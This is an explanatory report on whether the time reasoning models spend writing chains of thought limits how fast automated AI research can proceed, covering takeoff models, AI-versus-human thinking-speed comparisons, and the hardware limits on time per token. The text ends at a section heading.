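# Does the time AI models spend reasoning limit how fast they can do research?

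## Why reasoning time might slow automated research

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude write text one small piece at a time. Since late 2024, the most capable of them have been reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. More working tends to improve the answers, but it takes longer. AI companies already use these models for part of their own research and want to use them for much more of it. Forecasters estimating how quickly AI would then improve often assume that the automated researchers will be both very numerous and much faster than people. Buying more computers lets a company run more of these researchers, but does much less to speed each one up, because reasoning in which each step builds on the last takes about as long on many chips as on the few that one copy of the model needs.

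### One token at a time

The unit that a language model reads and writes is the token, about three quarters of an English word on average. To write one, the model runs its network on the text so far. The network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, and the result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product:

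P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model has to generate tokens one after another, because the probabilities for each token depend on all the tokens before it. It can read a long paper far faster than it could write one, because the tokens of a prompt all exist at the start and the chips can process them in parallel.

A single pass through a network of L layers allows only L steps in sequence. A model can take more steps by writing down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, which it can read and build on in later passes. Writing n tokens therefore allows roughly n × L sequential steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists longer chains of thought, deeper networks and longer searches as ways to add serial steps. It argues that advanced reasoning, planning and scientific discovery include problems that highly parallel designs cannot solve efficiently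 without such steps.

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The launch announcement included a chart of o1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, against the compute used to answer. The score rose fairly steadily, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale. If ten times the compute raises the score by one step, two steps take a hundred times as much and three take a thousand. When all of that compute goes into one chain of thought, the wait grows in the same proportion.

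The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), described this as a shift from scaling up training to scaling up inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. In a thread reproduced in the forum post *beware of the new scaling paradigm*, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds, but that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". He suggested that a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth the cost. Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, called it a bold choice to make users wait longer, but added that o1 was not that much slower, because inference had become so much faster since 2023.

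### Serial speed and throughput

Suppose a loaf of bread takes four hours to make. A bakery with a hundred ovens and a hundred bakers can make a hundred times as many loaves as a bakery with one of each, but a customer who orders a loaf still waits four hours, because the dough has to rise before it can bake.

A language model's throughput is the number of tokens per second that a whole installation produces across all the streams of text it is writing. Its serial speed is the tokens per second in one stream, which is what a single user or AI researcher experiences. The time a chain of thought takes is its length divided by the serial speed, so running more streams on more machines doesn't shorten it. At 100 tokens per second, a common rate for large models by the end of 2024, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. A million tokens take 2 hours and 47 minutes, and 100 million take about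 eleven and a half days, so a single chain that ran for weeks at that speed would be well over 100 million tokens long.

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, written before the first reasoning models, considered a language model trained on a large fraction of the world's AI chips. It estimated that the same computing budget could run the finished model at a total of at least 20 million tokens per second. A single stream at the time produced 10 to 100 tokens per second, so the budget could support somewhere between 200,000 and two million streams at once, each no faster than if it ran alone.

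### What a takeoff model calculates

"Takeoff" usually means a period in which AI does so much of AI research that each advance speeds up the next, and a takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast that would go. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* explains the idea with coding assistants. An assistant that does 1% of the work of making the next AI speeds it up slightly. A better one might do 5% or 50%, and a system that could do anything a human does would do all of it. Such a system would also work faster than people, and a company could start millions of copies for much less than it costs to train millions of employees.

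One such model is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It tracks the "effective compute" of the largest training run, which is the product of the quality of AI software, the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Doubling the quality of the software doubles effective compute even if nobody buys more chips. Automated researchers would improve the software, so the model requires an estimate of how much research they get done in a month.

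A group of 10,000 AI researchers who think at human speed does as much thinking per day as 100 who think a hundred times faster. But on a problem that needs a year of human thought in strict sequence, the large group would take a year and the small one less than four days. On a problem that splits cleanly into 10,000 parts, the two would finish together. A takeoff model therefore needs to specify the number of AI researchers, their speed (the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, gives both), and how far research can be split up. Standard growth models generously assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already, according to *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026).

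### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a delay goes as follows.

1. Hard research problems need long chains of thought. (See "Faster chips, several tokens at once and shorter chains".)
2. A chain of thought is sequential: the model cannot write a token before the tokens it depends on. (See the same section, on writing several tokens at once.)
3. Each token takes some minimum time to produce. (See "What sets the minimum time per token".)
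4. More chips allow more chains at the same time, but do not shorten any one of them. (See "Which reasoning can be shared among parallel attempts".)
5. So automated research will go more slowly than the number of AI researchers suggests.

The conclusion needs more checking than any of the premises. This report checks it against the speed of human thought ("How to compare an AI's thinking speed with a person's"), the other things that take up a research project's time ("Where the hours go when AI systems do research"), and the time it takes to train a new model ("Long chains also slow the training of the next model"). It also checks the conclusion in the takeoff models ("How takeoff models count fast researchers and many researchers").

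There is decent evidence that research needs long chains of reasoning. In a second essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord suggests that extra inference helps most with tasks that people do by slow, methodical reasoning and tasks that take people a long time. Much of research fits both descriptions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimated the length of task that models can complete without a written chain of thought, and found that it has doubled roughly every year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had earlier found that the length of task models can complete without that restriction doubles every few months. If both trends hold, the longest tasks models can complete will depend more and more on written reasoning. But neither trend measures how many tokens a research problem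 takes, and a better-trained model may need fewer for the same work.

Whether reasoning has to be sequential depends on the problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, on a page that accompanies the serial-scaling paper, use the example of balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a formula gives its position at any time without tracking the bounces. With five balls, every collision depends on the ones before it, so step 99 has to be worked out before step 100, and extra processors don't help. Research contains both kinds of problem. A lab with a thousand unrelated ideas can try them all at once, while a proof whose tenth lemma relies on the ninth is more like the five balls. It is easy to mistake one kind for the other, because a problem that seems to need a long sequence of steps sometimes turns out to have a formula.

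The minimum time per token is a fairly loose limit, because each token takes a great many clock cycles and designers can cut the time per token without changing the clock speed. An older version of the argument for this limit, in the forum question *are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ml*, relied on clock speeds. The questioner noted that Intel was already selling a 3-gigahertz chip in 2002 and thought serial processing was near its fundamental limits. A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considered an extreme design in which each of a model's 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) gets its own circuit. By this very rough estimate, the machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain and need about 310,000 times the silicon of an ordinary AI chip of the day. Nobody is going to build it, but the estimate suggests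 that cost and engineering will set the minimum time per token for the next few years, and that the physical minimum is far lower.

Adding chips does not shorten a chain of dependent steps, almost by definition, and this applies to more than generating text. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test an improvement before starting the next round. AI experiments also have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for the results of others. More compute allows more streams of experiments to run in parallel, but speeding up a single stream takes a technological advance such as faster chips. Trammell concludes only that this could delay an explosion in AI progress, and he calls the size of the effect an empirical question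 that has barely been studied.

Even if all four premises are right, the conclusion follows only if writing chains of thought takes up a good part of a project's time. If AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish, halving the time per token will barely shorten the project. The conclusion is also modest, because research could move "more slowly than the number of researchers suggests" and still be very fast. A common reply is that models already think about 300 times faster than people.

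### The 2024 post and its broader claim

An early post linking chains of thought (COT) to takeoff speed was Logan Zoellner's "COT Scaling implies slower takeoff speeds," published on LessWrong on September 28, 2024, about two weeks after o1 was released. Zoellner argued that extra inference compute can substitute for extra training compute, so anyone can see what the next model will do with 100 times the training compute by giving the current model 100 times the inference compute. New abilities would then appear first in a slow and expensive form, and the world would get a preview of them before they became cheap.

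Critics answered that more thinking time can only partly make up for a weaker model. They argued that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, could not have passed the AIME math exam however long it thought. And if AI researchers found a design 100 times more efficient than the current one, AI abilities would still jump.

The word "slower" also misled people, because Zoellner was using it in a sense common in the field, where AI goes from below human ability to above it over months or years in a slow takeoff, and over hours or days in a fast one. A slow takeoff in this sense can begin and end sooner than a fast one. Later the same day, Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, asked people to write "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and guessed that smooth takeoffs would on average come earlier, since AI would have been helping with AI development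 all along. Forecasts at the time did not show a delay from reasoning models. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, the forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence on the site Metaculus moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, a change within its usual range of fluctuation.

The Forethought essay on governance gives the most careful version of the claim that AI's effects would arrive gradually. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference to perform at its best, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and the model's initial effect on the world is correspondingly smaller. The first systems to match human workers might also cost more than the workers do.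 This argument is about the supply and price of compute, and it would hold even if reasoning took no time.

The claim about wall-clock delay is narrower, and it would hold even if chips were free. Suppose a lab uses 100 times the usual compute on a question. If it runs 100 separate attempts in parallel and picks the best, it waits no longer than it would for one. If it instead runs a single chain of reasoning for 100 times as long, it uses at least as much compute and waits 100 times as long. Either way, the lab's chips can work through only about 1% as many questions in a month. Twice as many chips would double that number but wouldn't shorten the wait for the long chain, while chips that generated each token in half the time would halve the wait.

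## How to compare an AI's thinking speed with a person's

Vladimir Nesov gave the figure of 300 times in a comment under Zoellner's 2024 post. By the conversion used for *AI 2027*, the same model would think only about 7.5 times faster than a person. Both estimates divide the speed at which a model writes tokens by the speed at which a person thinks in words. But to predict when its research will finish, a lab needs to know how long the model and a person would each take to do the same work, and even a fast model can take a long time if it writes a lot.

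### The thinking-speed multiple

The thinking-speed multiple is the time a person needs for a task divided by the time an AI needs for it:

M = T / (n/s + w)

Here T is the person's time, n is the number of tokens the model writes in sequence, s is its serial speed, and w is the time it spends waiting, such as for a program to run.

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and a model working on it writes 100 tokens per second and spends a total of 200 seconds waiting. If the model needs 100,000 tokens, it finishes in 20 minutes, which is 24 times as fast as the person. If it needs a million, it takes 2 hours and 50 minutes and is only 2.8 times as fast. If it needs ten million, it takes almost 28 hours and is slower than the person, even though it still writes 100 tokens per second.

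Now suppose that the person also thinks the task through in words, v tokens' worth of them, at r tokens per second. Then T = v/r, and if the model doesn't have to wait,

M = (s/r) × (v/n)

People usually compare tokens per second with words per second, which gives the ratio s/r. This ratio equals the multiple only if v/n is 1, meaning the model uses exactly as many tokens as the person has verbal thoughts. If the model uses ten times as many, the ratio overstates its speed tenfold.

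A word from a model and a word of human thought don't necessarily represent the same amount of work. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explained why comparing word counts could understate or overstate a model's speed. It could understate the speed because a model's words are often finished work, such as code or an argument with references, which a person would take much longer to produce than to think about. It could overstate the speed because models are verbose, so each of their words conveys less than one of a person's. Steinhardt thought training could remove much of the verbosity but wasn't sure it could make models as concise as the shorthand in which people think.

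### Exchange rates between people and tokens

Steinhardt estimated that people think at about 380 words per minute. That is about 500 tokens per minute, so a model writing 100 tokens per second would be 12 times faster. His estimate comes from a 2016 study by Korba, which separates "elliptic" thought, the flashes of words that people actually have, from "extended" thought, the same flashes spelled out as full sentences. Elliptic thought runs at about 380 words per minute and extended thought at about 4,200. Steinhardt chose the elliptic figure partly because it was close to most of the other human speeds he considered. People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at 300 and can follow compressed speech at about 400.

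With the extended figure, the person would think at 93 tokens per second, and the model would have almost no speed advantage. That figure is arguably the right one, since models mostly write out their reasoning in sentences.

*AI 2027* takes its rate for human thinking from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement on computing power. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which puts a person at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. The AI researchers in that forecast write 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of the year, which is 17 to 32 times human speed at Dean's rate. Dean rounds the year's average to 20 times.

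Nesov assumed that a person produces one token of relevant reasoning per second and works eight hours a day. At that rate, a person needs about a month to think a million tokens. A model that generates 100 tokens per second is then 100 times faster while the person is working, and because it runs around the clock, it produces 300 times as many tokens per day.

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses typing speed instead, which is perhaps one word per second for a fast typist.

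| Source | What counts as human thinking | Human tokens per second | Multiple at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, extended | Thoughts spelled out in full sentences | 93 | 1.1 |
| Dean | Words of thought | 13 | 7.5 |
| Steinhardt, elliptic | Flashes of words | 8.3 | 12 |
| *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* | Words typed | 1.3 | 75 |
| Nesov | Relevant reasoning, eight hours a day | 1 | 300 |

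The table counts each token as three quarters of a word. Erdil assumed that 50 tokens make only about 20 words, which would lower the typing figure from 75 to 40.

Nesov's multiple is 40 times Dean's. A factor of three comes from the working day, and it belongs in any forecast of calendar time because models don't have to stop for sleep. (With a 40-hour week it would be 4.2.) The remaining factor of 13 comes from what counts as thinking. One token per second is 45 words per minute, far slower than speech, so Nesov must be leaving out most of what a person thinks. That is reasonable if most of it is repetition and distraction, but chains of thought contain plenty of repetition too. Because Nesov counted every token of the model's and discounted only the person's words, the comparison makes the model look faster than it is.

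None of these rates can be right for every kind of work. The number of tokens models actually write on a task is more useful.

### How long the chains are

According to Steinhardt, models in 2023 could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and the quality dropped sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, at 52.8 tokens per second, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. A response of that length takes about 40 minutes.

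Most tasks need less. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives average token use per task on the Intelligence Index, a set of ten evaluations that mixes office work, programming and hard exam questions. The company ran each model at several effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 22,000 tokens per task at the lowest setting and 78,000 at the highest, while Opus 5 wrote between 15,000 and 73,000. At Fable's speed of 66 tokens per second, 78,000 tokens take about 20 minutes.

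A model that writes fewer tokens doesn't always finish sooner. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting, while the median for models in its price range was 12.6 minutes. Yet Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens over the whole index, fewer than the median model's 72.6 million.

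Some runs are far longer. Anthropic describes Fable 5, on its page for the later *Claude Fable 5.2*, as suited to days-long tasks that previous models couldn't sustain. A model writing a single stream at 60 tokens per second produces at most 5.2 million tokens in 24 hours, and fewer if it has to wait for tools. A chain of ten million tokens would therefore take current models about two days at best. The models would also have to work from notes or summaries, because they can hold only about a million tokens of text at once.

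When agents are reported to use millions of tokens on a single programming task, most of those tokens are usually repeated input. An agent writes a little, runs a tool, and then processes the whole conversation again with the result added. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that this repeated input made up most of the total. Models read much faster than they write, and much of the input comes from a cache, where the provider keeps the results of earlier processing. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports cached tokens separately because they dominate the raw totals, but providers charge about a tenth as much for them as for new input. Only the tokens that the model writes, one after another, belong in n.

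Harder tasks tend to take more tokens, but the relationship is loose. Bai and colleagues compared each problem's token total with experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need, and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, while 11.1% of those rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Two runs of the same model on the same problem typically differed by a factor of two, and in extreme cases by a factor of 30. These totals include input tokens, so they are only a rough guide to how much the model wrote. But if the number of written tokens varies nearly as much, the thinking-speed multiple will vary widely even among tasks that a person would finish in the same time.

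The table below shows how long a model takes to write a chain of thought, and how long a person would take to think the same number of tokens. The human times assume eight hours of thinking every day.

| Length of chain | AI at 100 tokens per second | AI at 1,000 tokens per second | Person at Dean's rate | Person at Nesov's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand tokens | 17 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2 hours | 3.5 days |
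| 10 million tokens | 28 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes | 26 days | 11 months |
| 1 billion tokens | 116 days | 11.6 days | 7 years | 95 years |

A billion-token reasoning chain would delay a research project for months at 100 tokens per second, and for more than a week at ten times that speed. But by Nesov's count, the chain would contain a lifetime of human thought, so the AI would be slower than a person only if it needed hundreds of times as many words as the person to reach the same result.

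### When more thinking stops helping

So far, the gains from longer chains of reasoning shrink quickly, which gives labs less reason to let the chains grow until the wait becomes too long. In the comparison of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, Fable's score rose from 47 to 51 as its output increased from 22,000 to 38,000 tokens per task. Increasing the output to 61,000 tokens added two more points, and increasing it again to 78,000 added none. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that using eleven times as many tokens raised Fable's score from 58 to 66.

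Bai and colleagues saw something similar in repeated attempts at one problem. When they ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An agent that has gone wrong early will run for longer, and stopping it sooner wouldn't have made the attempt succeed, so this doesn't prove that long thinking is useless. The models were also poor at stopping when they couldn't solve a problem. They generally spent more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, and for one model, Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens.

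Better models don't always need longer chains of thought either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra tied for first place in the company's index of coding agents while using the fewest tokens of any agent in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with a simulated delay of about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

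All of these tests use tasks that take models minutes or perhaps an hour. The gains from longer thinking might level off much later on a research problem that takes a good scientist years.

### Can a weaker thinker make up for it with time?

Nesov argued in the comment that the flat part comes early enough for AI to stay ahead of people. Suppose a capable person solves a hard problem in a month, and a less capable person has failed to solve it in 20 years. Nesov thought the second person would be unlikely to succeed in 40 years. If the same is true of models, a model that can solve a hard problem at all will probably solve it sooner than people do, because its speed advantage is larger than the range over which extra thinking helps.

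At Nesov's rate, 20 years of human thought is about 200 million tokens, which a model writes in a little over three weeks. A model that hasn't found the answer in the month that the capable person needed is therefore already past the 20-year point of hopelessness. At Dean's rate, 20 years is 2.8 billion tokens, which the model needs nearly eleven months to write. It could then be much slower than the capable person and still find the answer. Whether the argument works depends on the exchange rate between tokens and human thinking time, which nobody has measured.

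Someone replied that Nesov's case was too easy, because results improve with the logarithm of thinking time, so doubling it from 20 years to 40 should achieve little. The fair test would be whether someone who fails after 100 months could succeed after 10,000, which isn't obvious. Nesov answered that the curve levels off even on a logarithmic scale. The first thousandfold increase in reasoning might help a great deal, but o1-style training gave no assurance that a second would, especially for a system whose thinking was worse to begin with. Problems that break down into simpler ones are an exception, but Nesov didn't count those as truly hard.

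Another commenter thought human experience was a bad guide to what very long thinking achieves. Persistence and intelligence tend to go together in people, so few mediocre thinkers have spent decades on one problem. Nobody thinks for thousands of years either, and the commenter estimated that a whole career on one problem is less than 1,000 times as long as a good two-hour think. But a career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long, so people do have some experience of very long thinking, though almost all of it comes from people who were good at the subject.

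The evidence since then doesn't settle the matter. Nesov's claim was about a fixed level of ability. Models went from a few thousand useful tokens in 2023 to runs lasting days in 2026, which seems to count against the expectation that long reasoning would stay useless, but the later models were also better. Effort settings change how much a model reasons while holding the model fixed. Gains across those settings flatten as Nesov expected, but only over a roughly tenfold range, not a millionfold one.

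### Is there such a thing as general thinking speed?

Erdil's post started a longer dispute about whether it makes sense to ask how fast an AI thinks. Erdil held that the models of the day didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, because a comparison of speed has to account for the quality of the thinking. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but Erdil would have called GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. If speed were measured by counting tokens, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4. Erdil also thought that systems that handle broader and harder tasks generally need more time per step.

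Such a tradeoff doesn't imply that AI will end up thinking at human speed. *LLMs can be faster* (2025), by the essayist Gwern, points out that no law of nature limits thought to human speed.

The opposing view was that AI is far faster than people at every task it can do. One commenter gave arithmetic, text and art as examples. Another calculated that a model writing 50 tokens per second produces 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes, but admitted that most of the lines were boilerplate.

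Erdil called the general claim a tautology. People only say that AI can do a task once it beats the best humans under normal conditions, and by then it is fast. When computers played Go like decent amateurs, nobody said they had mastered the game, although one could equally have called them superhuman but very slow. Erdil's main counterexample was chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An ordinary computer could have matched him, but only with orders of magnitude more time than he had.

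Erdil's point is that a machine is slower than a person if it needs a thousand hours to match one hour of the person's thought, regardless of who would win with equal time. A critic objected that extra time for both sides used to favor the human, whose search was more selective. This is true of correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, but it doesn't change Erdil's point.

The claim held up better when it was limited to machine-learning systems. In that version, once a system reaches human level at a task, it can do the task significantly faster than a human. Nobody in the discussion gave a clear counterexample. The old chess engines don't count, because programmers wrote their search rules by hand. But the discussion took place before o1. A reasoning model that tries one approach after another in a long chain of thought is doing a kind of search, and search made the chess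 engines slow.

One commenter combined most of both positions by arguing that speeds are comparable only on tasks that both AI and people can do, and should be compared on the hardest of those. On that basis, the commenter estimated that the models of the time worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI that can't do independent research has no research speed, and its speed at easier work doesn't show how fast it will be once it can do research. If its research comes to depend on extensive search, it could be slower than people at research and still faster at everything easier.

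Erdil agreed that such a phase might not last. The extra computing an AI needs to match the best people tends to fall steeply, so systems can go from much slower than humans to much faster in a short time. To speed up this way, a reasoning model would need to use fewer tokens, spend less time on each one, or both.

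## What sets the minimum time per token

A model that writes 100 tokens per second spends ten milliseconds on each one. In that time, its chips read the model's weights from memory, do the arithmetic for each layer in turn, and send each other partial results, often several hundred times. Adding chips speeds up the reading and the arithmetic but slows down the exchanges. Past a certain number, adding more of the same chips makes the model slower, because the exchanges add more time than the extra chips save.

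### Inside a single token

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. To generate a token, the chips running the model go through the layers in order. For each layer, they load the weights from memory into their arithmetic circuits and multiply them by the previous layer's output.

The chips also reread the stored context, called the key-value cache, for each new token. It holds what each layer computed about every earlier token. Patel and Singh calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) that 128,000 tokens of context take 43 gigabytes in Llama 3 70B. In GPT-3, which has an older design, the same context would take 618 gigabytes, more than the model's weights, which take 350 gigabytes.

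Generating a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations for Llama 3 70B. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about a million billion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. But the H100 can read only 3.35 terabytes per second from memory (its memory bandwidth). Reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights therefore takes 42 milliseconds, and the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of that time.

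Several chips can share the work of reading the weights. Each layer's weights form a few large matrices, and each chip can hold one block of every matrix. Each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips have to add up their parts before starting the next multiplication. The messages they exchange are small, typically a few kilobytes per chip, so most of the exchange time is spent on delays in sending them and waiting for the other chips.

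### Batching

Once a chip has loaded a weight, it can use it for many streams of text at nearly the same time. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a small network of 16 matrices totaling half a gigabyte. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, reading the matrices takes 330 microseconds, and the arithmetic for one input takes 1.6 microseconds. With a batch of 256 inputs, the reading takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic 400. The chip can read and compute at the same time, so it does 256 times as much work in about a fifth more time, which cuts the chip time per token by a factor of about 200.

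Reducing the batch from 256 streams to one saves almost no time per token, because the chip still needs 330 microseconds to read the matrices.

Batching slows real models down, mainly because the hardware has to read a separate stored context for each stream. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. Going from one stream to four lengthened each step by 25%, from 11.8 to 14.8 milliseconds. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) went from one stream to 256 on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and the time per token more than tripled.

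Long chains of thought make this worse, because the chain itself becomes stored context. The weights of Mistral Large 2 take up 244 gigabytes, and a stream with 100,000 tokens of context adds 36 gigabytes (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). With seven such streams, the chips read more context than weights, and beyond that the step time grows almost in proportion to the number of streams. A provider then has to choose between small batches, which are expensive, and slow tokens. Newer designs compress the context. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2.

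### The best number of chips

Erdil's paper turns these limits into a formula. For a model on a single chip, the time per token is

t = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of streams in the batch, and C the operations the chip can do per second. The left expression is the reading time and the right one is the arithmetic time. The formula takes the larger of the two instead of their sum because a chip can start loading the next layer's weights while still computing the current layer, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains.

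The two times are equal when b = pC / 2B, which is about 300 streams on an H100. Adding streams up to that number lowers the cost per token without slowing any stream down. Adding more slows every stream and doesn't reduce the cost further.

With G chips, the reading and arithmetic each take 1/G as long, but the model also has to wait for exchanges. At the efficient batch size, the time per token becomes

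t = 2LEh(√G − 1) + pN / GB

where L is the number of layers, E the number of exchanges per layer, and h the time a message takes to hop from one chip to the next. The square root appears because a matrix has two dimensions. It is most efficient to cut it into a grid of blocks, √G by √G, and each exchange then involves only one line of √G chips. If those chips form a ring, the messages travel around it twice, once to add up the partial results and once to hand out the totals. That takes 2(√G − 1) hops.

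As G grows, the reading time shrinks toward zero while the exchange time keeps rising, so some number of chips gives the lowest total. Write T for pN / B, the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and H for LEh, the time for one hop per exchange. If T is larger than H, setting the derivative to zero gives

G* = (T / H)^(2/3)

t_min = 3 H^(2/3) T^(1/3) − 2H

Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights and 100 layers, with four exchanges per layer. It runs on chips that each read 3.35 terabytes of memory per second, and each hop between chips takes one microsecond. One chip would need 299 milliseconds to read the weights, and H is 0.4 milliseconds. The model is then fastest on about 82 chips, where it writes a token every 10.1 milliseconds.

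| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.7 | 2.4 | 47 |
| 36 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 81 |
| 82 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 99 |
| 144 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 92 |
| 400 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 63 |
| 1,600 | 0.2 | 31.2 | 32 |

The model runs slower on 1,600 chips than on 16. Engineers would connect that many chips in a tree instead of rings, so the last rows overstate the delay, but it would still grow with the number of chips.

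Speed rises less than proportionally with memory bandwidth, because the minimum time depends on the cube root of T. Doubling the bandwidth in the example raises the speed from 99 to 128 tokens per second. Halving the time per hop instead raises it to 155. Chips from the company Groq have up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth each, 24 times as much as an H100, so the cube root predicts that they would be about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil compared this prediction with Groq's service, which was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

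The number of layers matters more than their width, since every layer adds exchanges. If the number of layers grows with model size in the usual way, the minimum time is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of weights. This agrees well with Google's measurements of its PaLM models. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest by the square root gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

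The example still overestimates the speed of Nvidia chips running standard software. Erdil's fuller version of the formula adds two fixed delays, about 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange and about 4 microseconds to launch each matrix multiplication. With 400 exchanges and 400 multiplications per token, these delays add 4.3 milliseconds, lowering the estimate from 99 to about 70 tokens per second.

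### What the fastest setting costs

In the simple model, top speed is cheap. At the best number of chips, exchanges take about twice as long as reading, so the chips do useful work for about a third of the time, and a token costs about three times as much as at the cheapest setting. (In the example, it is 2.8 times.)

Erdil calls this result unrealistic because it assumes that a message takes the same time whatever its size. Messages grow with the batch, and with 300 streams they are large enough to slow the exchanges. Running fast therefore requires a small batch, so only a few streams share each read of the weights.

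The fuller model takes this into account, and its cost per token rises steeply with speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), it gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second, with a single stream running on 48 H100s. At Erdil's rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that is about $219 per million tokens. A setup with eight chips and 58 streams writes 61 tokens per second in each stream for $1.31 per million. The last doubling of speed thus multiplies the cost per token by more than 160, although running slightly below the maximum would be much cheaper. A lab with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between many AI researchers and fast ones, which takeoff models treat in different ways.

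### Sparse models

Many recent models are sparse. Each layer has several smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and the model picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but each token uses 8 of 256 experts in most layers. A chip serving one stream can skip the rest, so T is much smaller than the model's size suggests.

If the trillion-parameter model from the example were sparse and read only 5% of its weights for each token, its best number of chips would fall from 82 to 11. But it would need 13 H100s just to hold the weights, and on those it would write about 310 tokens per second, three times as many as the dense version. This assumes the chips share the chosen experts evenly. In practice, some chips will have more work than others, and the rest will have to wait for them.

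The advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because different streams choose different experts. If a model uses one expert in s for each token, and the choices are random, then a batch of b streams needs a fraction of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

In DeepSeek-V3, s is 32. One stream needs 3% of the experts, 32 streams together need 64%, and 100 streams need 96%. A provider that fills its batches to keep prices low therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step.

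Erdil's fuller model gives a maximum single-stream speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 122 for Llama 405B. The limit is higher for DeepSeek-V3 partly because it is sparse and partly because it has 61 layers to Llama's 126, so it needs about half as many exchanges.

### Two earlier estimates

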